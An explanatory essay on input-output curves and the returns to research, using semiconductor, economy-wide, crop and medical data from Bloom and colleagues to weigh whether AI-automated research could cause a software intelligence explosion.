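# Input-output curves: measuring how research gets harder, and using the result to forecast AI progress

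## How an input-output curve is drawn and read

An input-output curve relates the research effort spent in a field to the level of performance the field has reached. Forecasters draw such curves to measure how much harder each improvement becomes as a technology advances. Computer chips are the standard example. Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip many times since the early 1970s, and each doubling has taken more research than the one before.

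Interest in the number comes largely from an argument about AI that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. He argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also outdo them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Better AI systems would do more research, but research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so whether an explosion follows depends on which effect is stronger. Researchers can estimate how fast the difficulty grows from records of past human research.

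Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the method in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He used chips as his example. Computing operations per second per dollar had risen about a million-fold over a period in which the research effort behind them rose 18-fold. Shulman concluded that progress could speed up if AI systems did the research, though some people take the 18-fold rise as a sign that progress will eventually stop. Twice as many computers can run twice as many copies of an AI worker, so each doubling of computing performance would roughly double the research workforce. In the historical data, a doubling of the workforce was enough for more than four doublings of performance. One of those doublings would offset the increased difficulty of research, and the others would make the next round faster.

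Shulman had done an early version of this analysis about ten years earlier at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mostly with data from Intel and other large chipmakers. MIRI also published the method's forerunner, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which proposed to "formalize return on investment curves". Yudkowsky wanted each side in the argument over Good's thesis to write down functions relating cumulative investment to output, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. One of his cases was Intel, whose research spending had grown exponentially while the power of its processors had grown even faster. He credited Shulman with the remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people, presumably the number it would have had if its staff had grown as fast as the power of its chips.

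Yudkowsky plotted progress against effort, while most people plotted it against time, because chips improve through engineers' work. Moore's law, the observation that transistor counts double at regular intervals, describes how fast human engineers solved a series of increasingly difficult problems. If faster engineers worked on the same problems, the old trend line would no longer apply. The economist Robin Hanson distrusted this kind of reasoning. He wanted forecasters to keep to concepts that had already proved useful in familiar cases, and difficulty can't be measured directly. Yudkowsky conceded that the historical difficulty curve is hard to observe. An input-output curve partly answers the objection, because headcounts, budgets and chip performance are all on record, and difficulty can be inferred by comparing them.

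### Counting doublings

The comparison is easiest in doublings. A million-fold gain is just under 20 doublings, since 20 doublings multiply a quantity by 1,048,576. An 18-fold rise in effort is a little over 4 doublings. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 4.8 doublings of output for each doubling of input, which agrees with the "four to five" that Shulman quoted to Patel. This ratio is called the returns to research, or r. On a chart with both axes marked in doublings, r is the slope of the curve.

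Research productivity can fall sharply even when r is high. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity as the growth rate of output divided by the research input, and found it falling sharply in one industry after another. In an imaginary field, performance doubles every two years and the number of researchers doubles every eight. After 40 years, performance has doubled 20 times and the number of researchers 5 times. The field still improves at the same annual rate as at the start, but with 32 times as many researchers, so research productivity has dropped by 97 per cent. Yet r is 20 divided by 5, or 4.

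The two measures differ because research productivity divides a growth rate by a quantity of research, while r divides a growth rate by another growth rate. If a field improves at a steady rate while its staff grows, its research productivity falls, whatever the value of r. Each doubling of performance requires 19 per cent more researchers than the last if r is 4, and four times as many if r is 0.5. Someone who knows only that research productivity is falling cannot tell these fields apart, which matters because the answer to the question about AI depends on r.

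Drawing the curve also requires choosing which inputs to count, and that choice can determine the result. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the example of chess programs, where one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster input growth lowers the estimate of r. Sometimes no defensible count exists. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom's team on a case it abandoned, the falling price of artificial light. The price was well recorded, but the gains came from electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and the team did not know how to add up the research behind all of them.

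How fast progress appears also depends on how output is measured. A chess program's rating rises by roughly the same amount each time its computing power doubles, so progress can look slow when measured in rating points and fast when measured by the computing power that would produce the same gain. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the measure one would expect to grow exponentially in the long run when research input does.

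### The equation behind the ratio

Most work on these curves rests on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy. Later researchers applied it to single technologies. It reads:

(1/A) × (dA/dt) = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, the level of technology. It equals the rate of change of A, dA/dt, divided by A. I is the research input at that moment. The other three symbols are constants that researchers have to estimate.

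- θ (theta) sets the overall pace and absorbs the choice of units.
- β (beta) measures how strongly further proportional progress gets harder as A rises. If β is 0, the thousandth doubling is as easy as the first. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given research team can achieve to 0.71 of what it was.
- λ (lambda) measures how much the rate of progress rises when more research goes on at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the researchers to do that, because people working in parallel partly repeat one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

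Now suppose that A and I have both been growing at steady exponential rates, g_A and g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A, while I^λ grows at the rate λ × g_I. The product stays still only if these cancel, which means λ × g_I = β × g_A. Rearranged:

r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

So anyone who knows the two growth rates can estimate r by dividing one by the other, which gives the same count of doublings as before. Returns (r) are high when parallel research adds a lot (large λ) or when difficulty rises slowly (small β).

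Steady growth rates alone cannot separate λ from β. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.25 has the same r, 4, as one with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.1, so their records would look identical under steady growth. They would differ only if something disturbed that growth. If the number of staff doubled overnight, for example, the pace of progress would double in the first field but rise by about 32 per cent in the second. Erdil and colleagues point out that estimating all three constants requires growth figures for at least three separate periods, and more if the data are noisy. Many fields have only a single average over a decade.

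The division can also go wrong when growth has not been steady. If a laboratory's staff has stayed the same size for years but it keeps making improvements at a declining rate, g_A is above zero while g_I is zero. The quotient is then infinite, though the true r may be modest, because the laboratory is still benefiting from a level of effort it reached long ago. Less extreme cases are common. Erdil and colleagues call the division the "naive method" and recommend it for rough estimates only. For one chess engine, it gave an r almost three times as high as a full statistical fit did. They also show that it works well when research input has only ever risen and λ is large.

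Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines r differently, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of *cumulative* research, meaning all the work ever done in the field. When λ is 1, adding up the Jones equation over time shows that A^β rises in proportion to total research. Once a field is well past its beginnings, doubling that total therefore multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings, so r is 1/β. Under steady exponential growth, total research and current research input grow at the same rate, so r is the same whichever one is used to define it.

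### When AI systems do the research

So far the research input has come from outside the technology, with universities and firms deciding how many people to hire. The forecasting argument begins with the case where the technology itself supplies the input. Forecasters usually study this case for AI software on a fixed stock of hardware. Shulman gave Patel a reason to look at software first, which is that a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, while a better algorithm can run immediately on every chip already installed. If AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without new hardware, this is called a software intelligence explosion.

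Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a short companion to the survey by Erdil and colleagues, sets out the condition for it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much human-equivalent research a given amount of computing yields. Let c be the fixed stock of computing power, and let AI systems do all the research. Then the research input is I = c × A. Put that into the Jones equation and the two powers of A combine:

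(1/A) × (dA/dt) = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

The sign of the exponent λ − β now determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises, and in the equation A reaches infinity at a finite date. This is called hyperbolic growth. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. A still increases without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Epoch AI calls the outcome above the threshold "foom" and the one below it "fizzle", names borrowed from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

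Comparing the length of each doubling with the one before it gives the same result. When A doubles, so does the AI workforce, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ. But the problems also become harder by a factor of 2^β, so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one. If λ = 1, then β = 1/r and the factor is 2^(1/r − 1).

Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

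| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 372 months |

With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum never passes 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. The equation therefore predicts an unlimited number of doublings in that time, which is impossible, so it must stop holding somewhere before month 41. With r = 0.5, the fifth doubling alone takes 16 years. The first doubling takes 12 months in all three cases, so an observer who watched only that one could not tell which case was under way.

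Forethought illustrates the reasoning by measuring research in "papers". In its example, one AI system writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, they take three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by that same factor, each later doubling is shorter still, and the total time approaches eight months however many doublings follow. Progress speeds up when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of systems writing them doubles each time.

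λ has no effect on which side of the threshold a field falls, but it does affect the speed. If r is 2 and λ is 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the series ends at 75 months instead of 41.

These formulas also apply to older arguments, such as Yudkowsky's deliberately naive extrapolation of Moore's law. In it, computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers. If the researchers themselves ran on computers, the next doubling would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the series would end at 36 months. This assumes β = 0, so research never gets harder and r is infinite. Yudkowsky did not believe the 36-month figure, but thought it pointed in the right direction. With the chip record's r of about 4.8, each doubling would take 0.58 times as long as the last, and the series would end at about 43 months (leaving aside the time needed to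 build factories and replace old chips). Rising difficulty of the kind seen in chips would therefore delay the end by only about 7 months.

Yudkowsky also recalled putting the question to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 2001 expected Moore's law to continue on its usual schedule even after machines had far surpassed human researchers. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the problems might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at solving them. This would mean that r equals 1, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for two unrelated quantities to match. Epoch AI sets this aside as a knife-edge case. Forethought can imagine progress staying near it if people put up barriers when AI advances too fast for comfort and take them down when it slows.

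### What the threshold takes for granted

Substituting c × A for I assumes that AI labour fully replaces human labour. While people still do an essential part of the work, doubling the efficiency of AI software less than doubles the research input, so the feedback is weaker than the equation implies, though not necessarily negligible. Shulman told Patel to watch for when AI contributes as much to research as people do, even if the systems still have obvious weaknesses. If the doubling time for software efficiency then fell from eight months to four, the next generation of systems would arrive sooner and give research a larger boost.

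Acceleration also requires that no other input runs short. Shulman's argument included this condition from the start, since anything research needs that better AI does not provide becomes the bottleneck. For AI software the obvious candidate is computing power for experiments, and Epoch AI warns that if experiments matter and do not come to need much less of it, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. Assuming fixed hardware has the opposite effect, because in reality firms would keep buying chips and research input could grow faster than A. The threshold for r also changes when outside resources grow along with the technology. Erdil and colleagues model an economy that reinvests its output in capital and uses that capital for research. Growth there accelerates if r + α is above 1, where α measures how strongly production depends on capital, so an r well below 1 can be enough.

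The worked example also keeps r constant through every doubling. A historical estimate is an average slope over the curve so far, and the curve may bend later. Shulman thought r for chips had already fallen somewhat as Moore's law slowed, though by less than one might expect, because the growth of research input had slowed too. Yudkowsky accepted that difficulty might jump at some point, but he objected to assuming, without evidence, that it would happen to jump just when AI systems took over the research. He expected large gains before any jump.

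Finally, the equation has no upper limit, but software running on real hardware must have one. Forethought expects r to fall as physical limits come near, and is unsure whether that would happen before or after enormous progress. The test of whether r is above 1 leaves out both the distance to the limit and the starting speed, though both greatly affect how far and how fast software improves. For example, with r at only 0.5, a first doubling that took one month would still lead to a 16-fold gain within 15 months. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to the Forethought analysis, models both the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software.

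## Semiconductors: eighteen times the research for the same rate of progress

The 18-fold rise that Shulman cited comes from a 2017 working paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, an early version of *Are ideas getting harder to find?* Chips were their leading example. They measured output by the number of transistors on a processor chip, which had doubled about every two years since 1971. They preferred this measure, the original and best-known form of Moore's law, to computing per watt or the cost of information technology. A doubling every two years equals growth of 35 per cent a year when continuously compounded, or about 41 per cent from one year to the next.

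They assumed a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, rather than measuring it year by year, because transistor counts lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. They noted that a real slowdown in Moore's law would only strengthen their case, since even more researchers would then be producing even less. The assumption is less cautious for estimating r, because if transistor counts grew more slowly than 35 per cent a year, there were fewer doublings of output and r is lower.

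### Counting the researchers

Bloom and colleagues measured research input by adding up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 chip firms around the world and 11 firms that make chipmaking equipment. They included companies that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving those out would have understated early research and exaggerated its later growth. Intel, the firm most people associate with Moore's law, accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the total in 1971.

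Much of these firms' spending is unrelated to packing more transistors onto a chip, so the team used patents to estimate the relevant share. For their narrow count, they weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. For Intel, that share was 75 per cent in 1970 and 8 per cent in 2010. For their broad count, they included all spending by specialist chip firms and used the patent weights only for conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung.

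They then divided the spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get an "effective number of researchers", the number that the budget could have hired at that wage. Dividing by the wage removes the effect of rising pay. It also adjusts for talent, because a growing industry that has to hire less able people will pay them less, so they will add less to the total. R&D spending includes laboratory equipment and materials, which the method also converts into researchers, so the 18-fold rise does not measure headcount.

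Research rose by a factor of 18 while transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. That is a fall of 6.8 per cent a year, or a halving every 10.3 years. If a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially, 18 times the research should have made transistor counts grow 18 times as fast.

### From an 18-fold rise to r

In the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, the transistor count doubled 21.5 times, while research rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5.2. This is slightly more than the 4.8 that follows from Shulman's round figure of a million-fold gain, because 21.5 doublings is a gain of about three million-fold. Each doubling of the transistor count took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before.

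Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with different sets of firms and reported the results as falls in research productivity. Because they held the growth of transistor counts constant, research effort rose by the same factor as productivity fell in each case. The last column of this table converts their figures to r.

| R&D counted | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | r |
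|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.2 |
| Broad, conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |

The four industry-wide counts put r between 4.6 and 7.2. Intel's own spending gives about half the baseline figure, but this is misleading because Intel was a small newcomer in 1971 that relied on other firms' research, and much of its later growth came from taking over a larger share of the work. Crediting all the progress to Intel's budget therefore greatly understates the research behind the early doublings. This matters for Shulman's earlier analysis at MIRI, which drew heavily on Intel's data. Yudkowsky's argument from Intel required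 only that r be above 1, which holds in every row of the table.

Bloom and colleagues discussed two possible errors in their numbers. First, ideas from outside the industry, such as a discovery in materials science, may have contributed to progress in chips. This would make chip research look more productive than it was, so it does not undermine their finding of a decline. It is a bigger problem for forecasts, because r would then include progress that chip researchers did not make, and AI systems working only on chips could not count on the same help. Second, the data may miss more of the early research than of the later research. In that case, effort rose less than 18-fold and the true r is higher than the estimate.

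Progress was also smooth partly because chipmakers treated the two-year doubling as a target. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to stay on the schedule the industry expected, while the underlying difficulty rose unevenly. He thought someone at Intel must know, but he saw no way to check from public data. If he was right, a period when progress became much harder would show up as a burst of spending rather than a delay, and averaging over 43 years would hide it.

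### Would AI workers have kept up?

If AI systems had done the chip industry's research, the million-fold gain in computing per dollar that Shulman cites would have let a fixed budget run a million times as many AI workers by the end of the period. The industry needed only 18 times as much labour, so the supply of labour would have grown by more than 50,000 times as much as the demand. Shulman told Patel that the 18-fold increase would be "trivial" in such a world.

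Computers already help engineers design chips, but this feedback is much weaker than Shulman's loop, which needs computers that do the thinking. In the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998. He couldn't say how much they would slow down, but he thought it badly wrong to expect them to add only as many transistors a year as Intel did in 1998. People did most of the thinking and used the computers as tools.

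Shulman's million-fold figure is for computing operations per second per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measured transistors per chip. The two can move differently because a transistor count leaves out what the chip costs and how much useful work it does. Yudkowsky noted that the speed at which processors carry out steps one after another fell off its trend in 2004, although transistor density stayed on trend. Computing per dollar is the right measure for Shulman's purpose because it determines how many AI workers a budget can run.

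His conclusion would hold here even if the estimates were far off. In the baseline count, research effort doubled every 10.3 years. As long as computing per dollar doubled more often than that, r was above 1, the level needed for progress to accelerate. Yudkowsky said that people usually quote doubling times of 12 months to three years for computing technologies. With a three-year doubling time, computing per dollar doubles 14.3 times in 43 years, and r is 3.4. Shulman told Patel that Epoch AI had found hardware efficiency doubling in about two years, which brings r back to about 5. Combining the three-year doubling time with the Intel-only count still gives an r of 1.7.

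The cost of computing also includes more than chips. Chips make up more than half of capital spending on AI data centres, according to industry research cited in IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*. Suppose they make up exactly half. If chips became half as expensive and nothing else changed, a data centre would cost three-quarters as much as before, so a dollar would buy only a third more computing. Later price cuts would help even less. A chip that did twice the work for the same price and the same electricity would help much more, because half as many chips, racks and buildings could do the same job. Recent progress has combined both kinds of improvement, so transistor counts probably overstate the gain in computing per dollar somewhat, though hardly by enough to push r below 1.

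The research input is a bigger problem for the argument. Shulman described the 18-fold rise as growth in the industry's labour force, but it covers all R&D spending, including test equipment and materials. AI workers could take over the thinking, but someone would still have to supply the equipment and materials. If experiments on real silicon also had to grow 18-fold, extra AI engineers would not have replaced them. Shulman allowed for such bottlenecks, but Bloom and colleagues did not separate labour from other spending, so their data do not show how soon the bottlenecks would appear.

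### What "harder" means

The economist Brad DeLong objected to the study's central comparison in *Must-Read* (2017), responding to an earlier draft that put the rise in research at 25-fold. He counted 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling, to 64 million, took 25 times as many researchers as the first, and DeLong did not see why this should surprise anyone. He argued that exponential growth is not the natural thing to expect just because exponential models are easy to write down.

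His example shows how much estimates of research productivity depend on how progress is measured. The later doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first and took 25 times the research. Each researcher had therefore become over a million times more productive in terms of density added, but 25 times less productive in terms of percentage growth.

Bloom and colleagues came close to conceding the point in the September 2017 working paper, where the rise was now 18-fold. They wrote that they had defined an idea as a proportional improvement, and that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose that definition because many theories of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, and they wanted to test this assumption, which failed for chips. Bloom and colleagues kept both the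 title and the 18-fold figure in the version they published in 2020.

A forecast of AI-driven progress doesn't depend on the argument over the word "harder". Doublings are the natural unit for such a forecast because each one doubles the AI workforce, whether the starting point is a chip from 1971 or one from 2014. The value of r is the same whether one describes 14 per cent more research per doubling as remarkably little, as DeLong could, or as evidence that exponential growth is getting harder, as Bloom and colleagues could.

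### Old chips, new factories and physical limits

A high r does not by itself make a fast feedback loop. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips and makes 50 more each year, and engineers invent a chip that runs twice as fast. A year later there are 100 old chips and 50 new ones, which together do the work of 200 old chips. Without the invention they would do the work of 150, so doubling the technology has raised total computing by only a third. If software had become twice as efficient instead, all 150 chips would have benefited at once, and the total would be equivalent to 300.

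Some hardware gains could still come quickly. Nvidia designs chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Shulman told Patel that if AI could do the work of a million chip designers in place of the 10,000 or more at Nvidia, the improvements possible with TSMC's existing manufacturing processes would arrive fairly soon. Further improvements would require new processes, which need new machines and usually new factories.

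The cost of factories already holds back the leading firms. In July 2025 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors that the company would build capacity for 14A, its next generation of chipmaking, only if it found a large outside customer to share the cost. "I will only invest when I'm confident those returns exist", he said, according to Fortune's *Intel's new CEO drops a bomb* (2025). Intel was short of customers, and more researchers would not have solved that directly.

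The calculation of r does not count capital spending as research input, although a new process cannot produce any chips without it. American chip firms spent $49.5 billion on plant and equipment in 2024, compared with $70.0 billion on R&D, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook*. Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment reached $135 billion in 2025, according to SEMI, the equipment makers' association. SEMI (2025) expected spending of $374 billion from 2026 to 2028 on equipment for factories that use 300-millimetre silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips.

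Yudkowsky concluded that an AI improving itself would not wait for better hardware. He compared an investment that returns 100-fold after a year with one that returns 1.001-fold after an hour. If the gains are reinvested every hour, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. An AI would therefore have good reason to work on its own code first, even if r were higher for chips than for software.

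Physical limits restrict how much hardware can improve. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the present kind could perform about 200 times more calculations per joule, which is 7.6 doublings. At one doubling every two years, that would take about 15 years.

With the same r of 5.2, factories would soon limit hardware progress. If AI systems did all the research, parallel work were fully effective (λ = 1) and the first doubling took two years, the Jones equation implies that the seventh doubling would take less than a month. Nobody could design, equip and fill a new generation of factories in a month, so hardware progress would fall behind the equation's prediction well before it reached physical limits.

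Further gains would need a different kind of chip. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. Davidson and colleagues used it to derive a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, compared with roughly 10¹³ today. The gap is a factor of three million, or 21.5 doublings, which is coincidentally how many times transistor counts doubled between 1971 and 2014. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed this ceiling. Davidson and colleagues called their paper a rough research note and expected that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reached a physical limit.

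Forecasts of when Moore's law would hit its limit have a poor record. According to Fortune (2024), some experts expected the end in 2010, when the most advanced chips were the 28-nanometre generation, and others expected it in 2020, at 5 nanometres. Chipmakers got past both. But a silicon atom is 0.21 nanometres wide, so transistors cannot keep shrinking for long.

### Chip progress since 2014

Bloom and colleagues' data series ends in 2014, so checking Shulman's guess that r has fallen somewhat requires more recent figures for both output and input. The available figures are rough.

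Chipmakers dispute the simplest version of the slowdown. Pressman (2017), in *Intel Keeps Insisting Moore's Law Isn't Dead*, reported that Intel was releasing new generations of smaller transistors less often, but maintained that it was still doubling transistor density every two years or less because each generation made a larger jump. According to TechSpot's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*, Gelsinger, who later ran Intel, accepted that Moore's law had slowed but hoped to go from 100 billion transistors in a package to a trillion before the end of the decade. That tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so if it took seven years, each doubling would take 2.1 years, close to the old pace. However, a package can hold several chips side by side or stacked, so its transistor count can keep rising even if the density of each chip improves more slowly.

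SIA reports that American chip firms increased their R&D spending by about 7.5 per cent a year from 2001 to 2024. Comparing this with the earlier series requires removing wage growth. If skilled wages rose by 3 per cent a year, an assumption made only for illustration, research effort grew by about 4.3 per cent a year in continuous terms, compared with 6.8 per cent in the older data. This fits Shulman's impression that inputs have grown more slowly. The table below gives r for several rates of chip progress, first with this wage adjustment and then with no adjustment, which treats every extra dollar as extra research.

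| Time for output to double | r with 3% wage growth | r without wage adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| 3 years | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 years | 4.0 | 2.4 |

These figures do not show that r has fallen. With a three-year doubling time and the wage adjustment, r is about where it was before 2014, because research growth and chip progress have slowed by roughly the same proportion. But the true value could be lower than the one in the middle column for several reasons. SIA's average starts in 2001, so more than half of the period it covers comes before the older series ends. Combined spending on R&D and capital has also grown faster than its historical trend since 2021. SIA counts only firms with headquarters in the United States, so it leaves out TSMC, Samsung and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, which do much of the work on smaller transistors. If their research grew faster than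 American research, the input grew faster than 4.3 per cent. Finally, dividing one growth rate by the other overstates r for a while after research growth slows.

American firms also spend on many things besides transistor density, including chip architecture, software and specialised products, so the SIA figures could err in the other direction too. A firm answer would require extending the patent-weighted series of Bloom and colleagues past 2014 and comparing it with measured computing per dollar. The rough figures can still put a bound on the decline. With the wage adjustment, r would be down to 1 only if chip performance now took 16 years to double. Without the adjustment, the doubling time would have to be almost 10 years, several times longer than even pessimists about Moore's law suggest.

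## The whole economy, crops and medicine: where research gets harder faster

Chips are an exception. Bloom and colleagues found that r was below 1 in almost every other field where they could estimate it, and about a third for the US economy as a whole.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured output by total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They measured research input by American investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. They adjusted it for wages, as they had for chips. From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 per cent a year, while TFP growth slowed by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, mostly because effort rose.

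Research productivity fell in the aggregate figures, even though TFP should include the gains from new kinds of product. Studying chips alone couldn't show this, because research could get harder within every product while staying equally productive overall if people kept inventing new kinds of product, as they did when electric power followed steam. But total research in these figures may have grown only because it is spread over more products, with no more effort going into each. Ruling that out requires studies of single fields.

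### Crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues studied four American crops from 1969 to 2009. They measured yields per acre, smoothed out the effects of weather, and compared research effort with yield growth over the following five years. Their narrow count of research covers only work on seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad count adds crop protection, including herbicides and pesticides. Yields of the four crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year on average.

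| Crop | Rise in seed research | Yearly change in research productivity | Rise in research including crop protection | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | −9.9% | 5.3-fold | −6.2% |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | −7.3% | 7.3-fold | −4.4% |
| Cotton | 11-fold | −3.4% | 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 2.0-fold | −3.3% |

The results depend heavily on whether pesticide research is counted along with seed research. Corn research grew either 23-fold or about fivefold, and cotton research became either less or more productive. Neither count is obviously right, because good pesticides raise yields just as better seeds do.

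Medicine has no natural equivalent of the transistor count, so Bloom and colleagues tried two measures. One was the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. The number of new drugs per unit of research fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, ending the period down fivefold. This measure gives a major cholesterol drug the same weight as one that few patients take.

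The other measure was years of life saved, calculated from the fall in deaths from a disease, its share of all deaths and the years of life lost per death. Nobody publishes long records of research spending by disease, so the team measured research effort by counting all scientific papers on the disease, and then only those that reported clinical trials. For cancer between 1975 and 2006, the number of papers rose 3.5-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2. When only trials were counted, effort rose 14-fold and productivity fell by a factor of 4.8. For heart disease between 1968 and 2011, productivity fell about fivefold when measured with all papers and 25-fold when measured with trials.

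The productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. A forecaster who fitted a curve to only the first ten years of data would have concluded that cancer research was getting easier.

### Why the economy's r is so much lower than that of chips

Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year in chips and by about 5 per cent a year in the whole economy. These rates are similar, but the values of r differ by a factor of more than 15 because r also depends on how fast output grew. If λ is 1, research productivity in the Jones equation is θ × A^(−β), which falls at β times the growth rate of A. So β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of output, and r is 1/β. For chips, β is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. For the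 economy, it is about 5 divided by 1.5, or about 3.3.

Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper gives these values of β, to which the last column adds r.

| Case | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| US firms, by stock-market value | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| US firms, by sales | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US firms, by employment | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Cotton, seed research | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 |
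| Wheat, with crop protection | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat, seed research | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn, seed research | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Cotton with crop protection has a β of −0.9, which would mean research got easier, so 1/β has no sensible meaning there. The rows for firms come from publicly listed companies that reported R&D in three successive decades. These rows are less reliable than the others because a firm can grow by taking customers from a rival, and the sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank.

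The version published in 2020 has a slightly lower β for the US economy, about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. Epoch AI's replication puts r at 0.25. If r is 0.32, each doubling of TFP takes almost nine times as much research as the one before, compared with 14 per cent more for each doubling of transistors.

Part of the gap is probably real. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research gets harder much more slowly in chips than in most fields, but that demand for computing drew so much research into the industry that research productivity still fell quickly. The two figures also measure different things. TFP growth weights each industry's improvement by that industry's share of the economy. If chips made up 1 per cent of spending, a 35 per cent yearly improvement in them would add only about 0.35 percentage points to TFP growth. The same inventions can therefore produce a high r when output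 is measured by chip improvement and a low r when it is measured by TFP.

A forecaster would predict that AI software progress fizzles out if they used the economy's r, and an explosion if they used the chip industry's. These values are too far apart for either to replace a measurement of r for software itself. That measurement has to use an output that determines how much research AI systems can do.

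### Disputes over the measurements

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make the broadest attack on the study in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Like DeLong, they object that the result for chips depends on measuring progress in percentages. They also object that the definition of constant progress changes from case to case. Bloom and colleagues define it as a constant percentage gain in chips, but as a constant number of added years in medicine, because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line. Crop yields have also risen in a straight line, yet the study measures them in percentages. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the unit that makes past progress look steady means any growth in the number of researchers will show up as falling productivity. In their recalculation for medicine, research productivity fell 1.9-fold when they measured progress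 in percentages, and rose 1.2-fold when they assumed that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last.

This is a good reason not to compare the medical declines with the others. It affects r much less, because Bloom and colleagues left medicine out of their β table, saying the units would matter. The crop figures stay in percentages, but if yields follow a straight line, percentage growth is slowing and a single r for the whole period is only an average.

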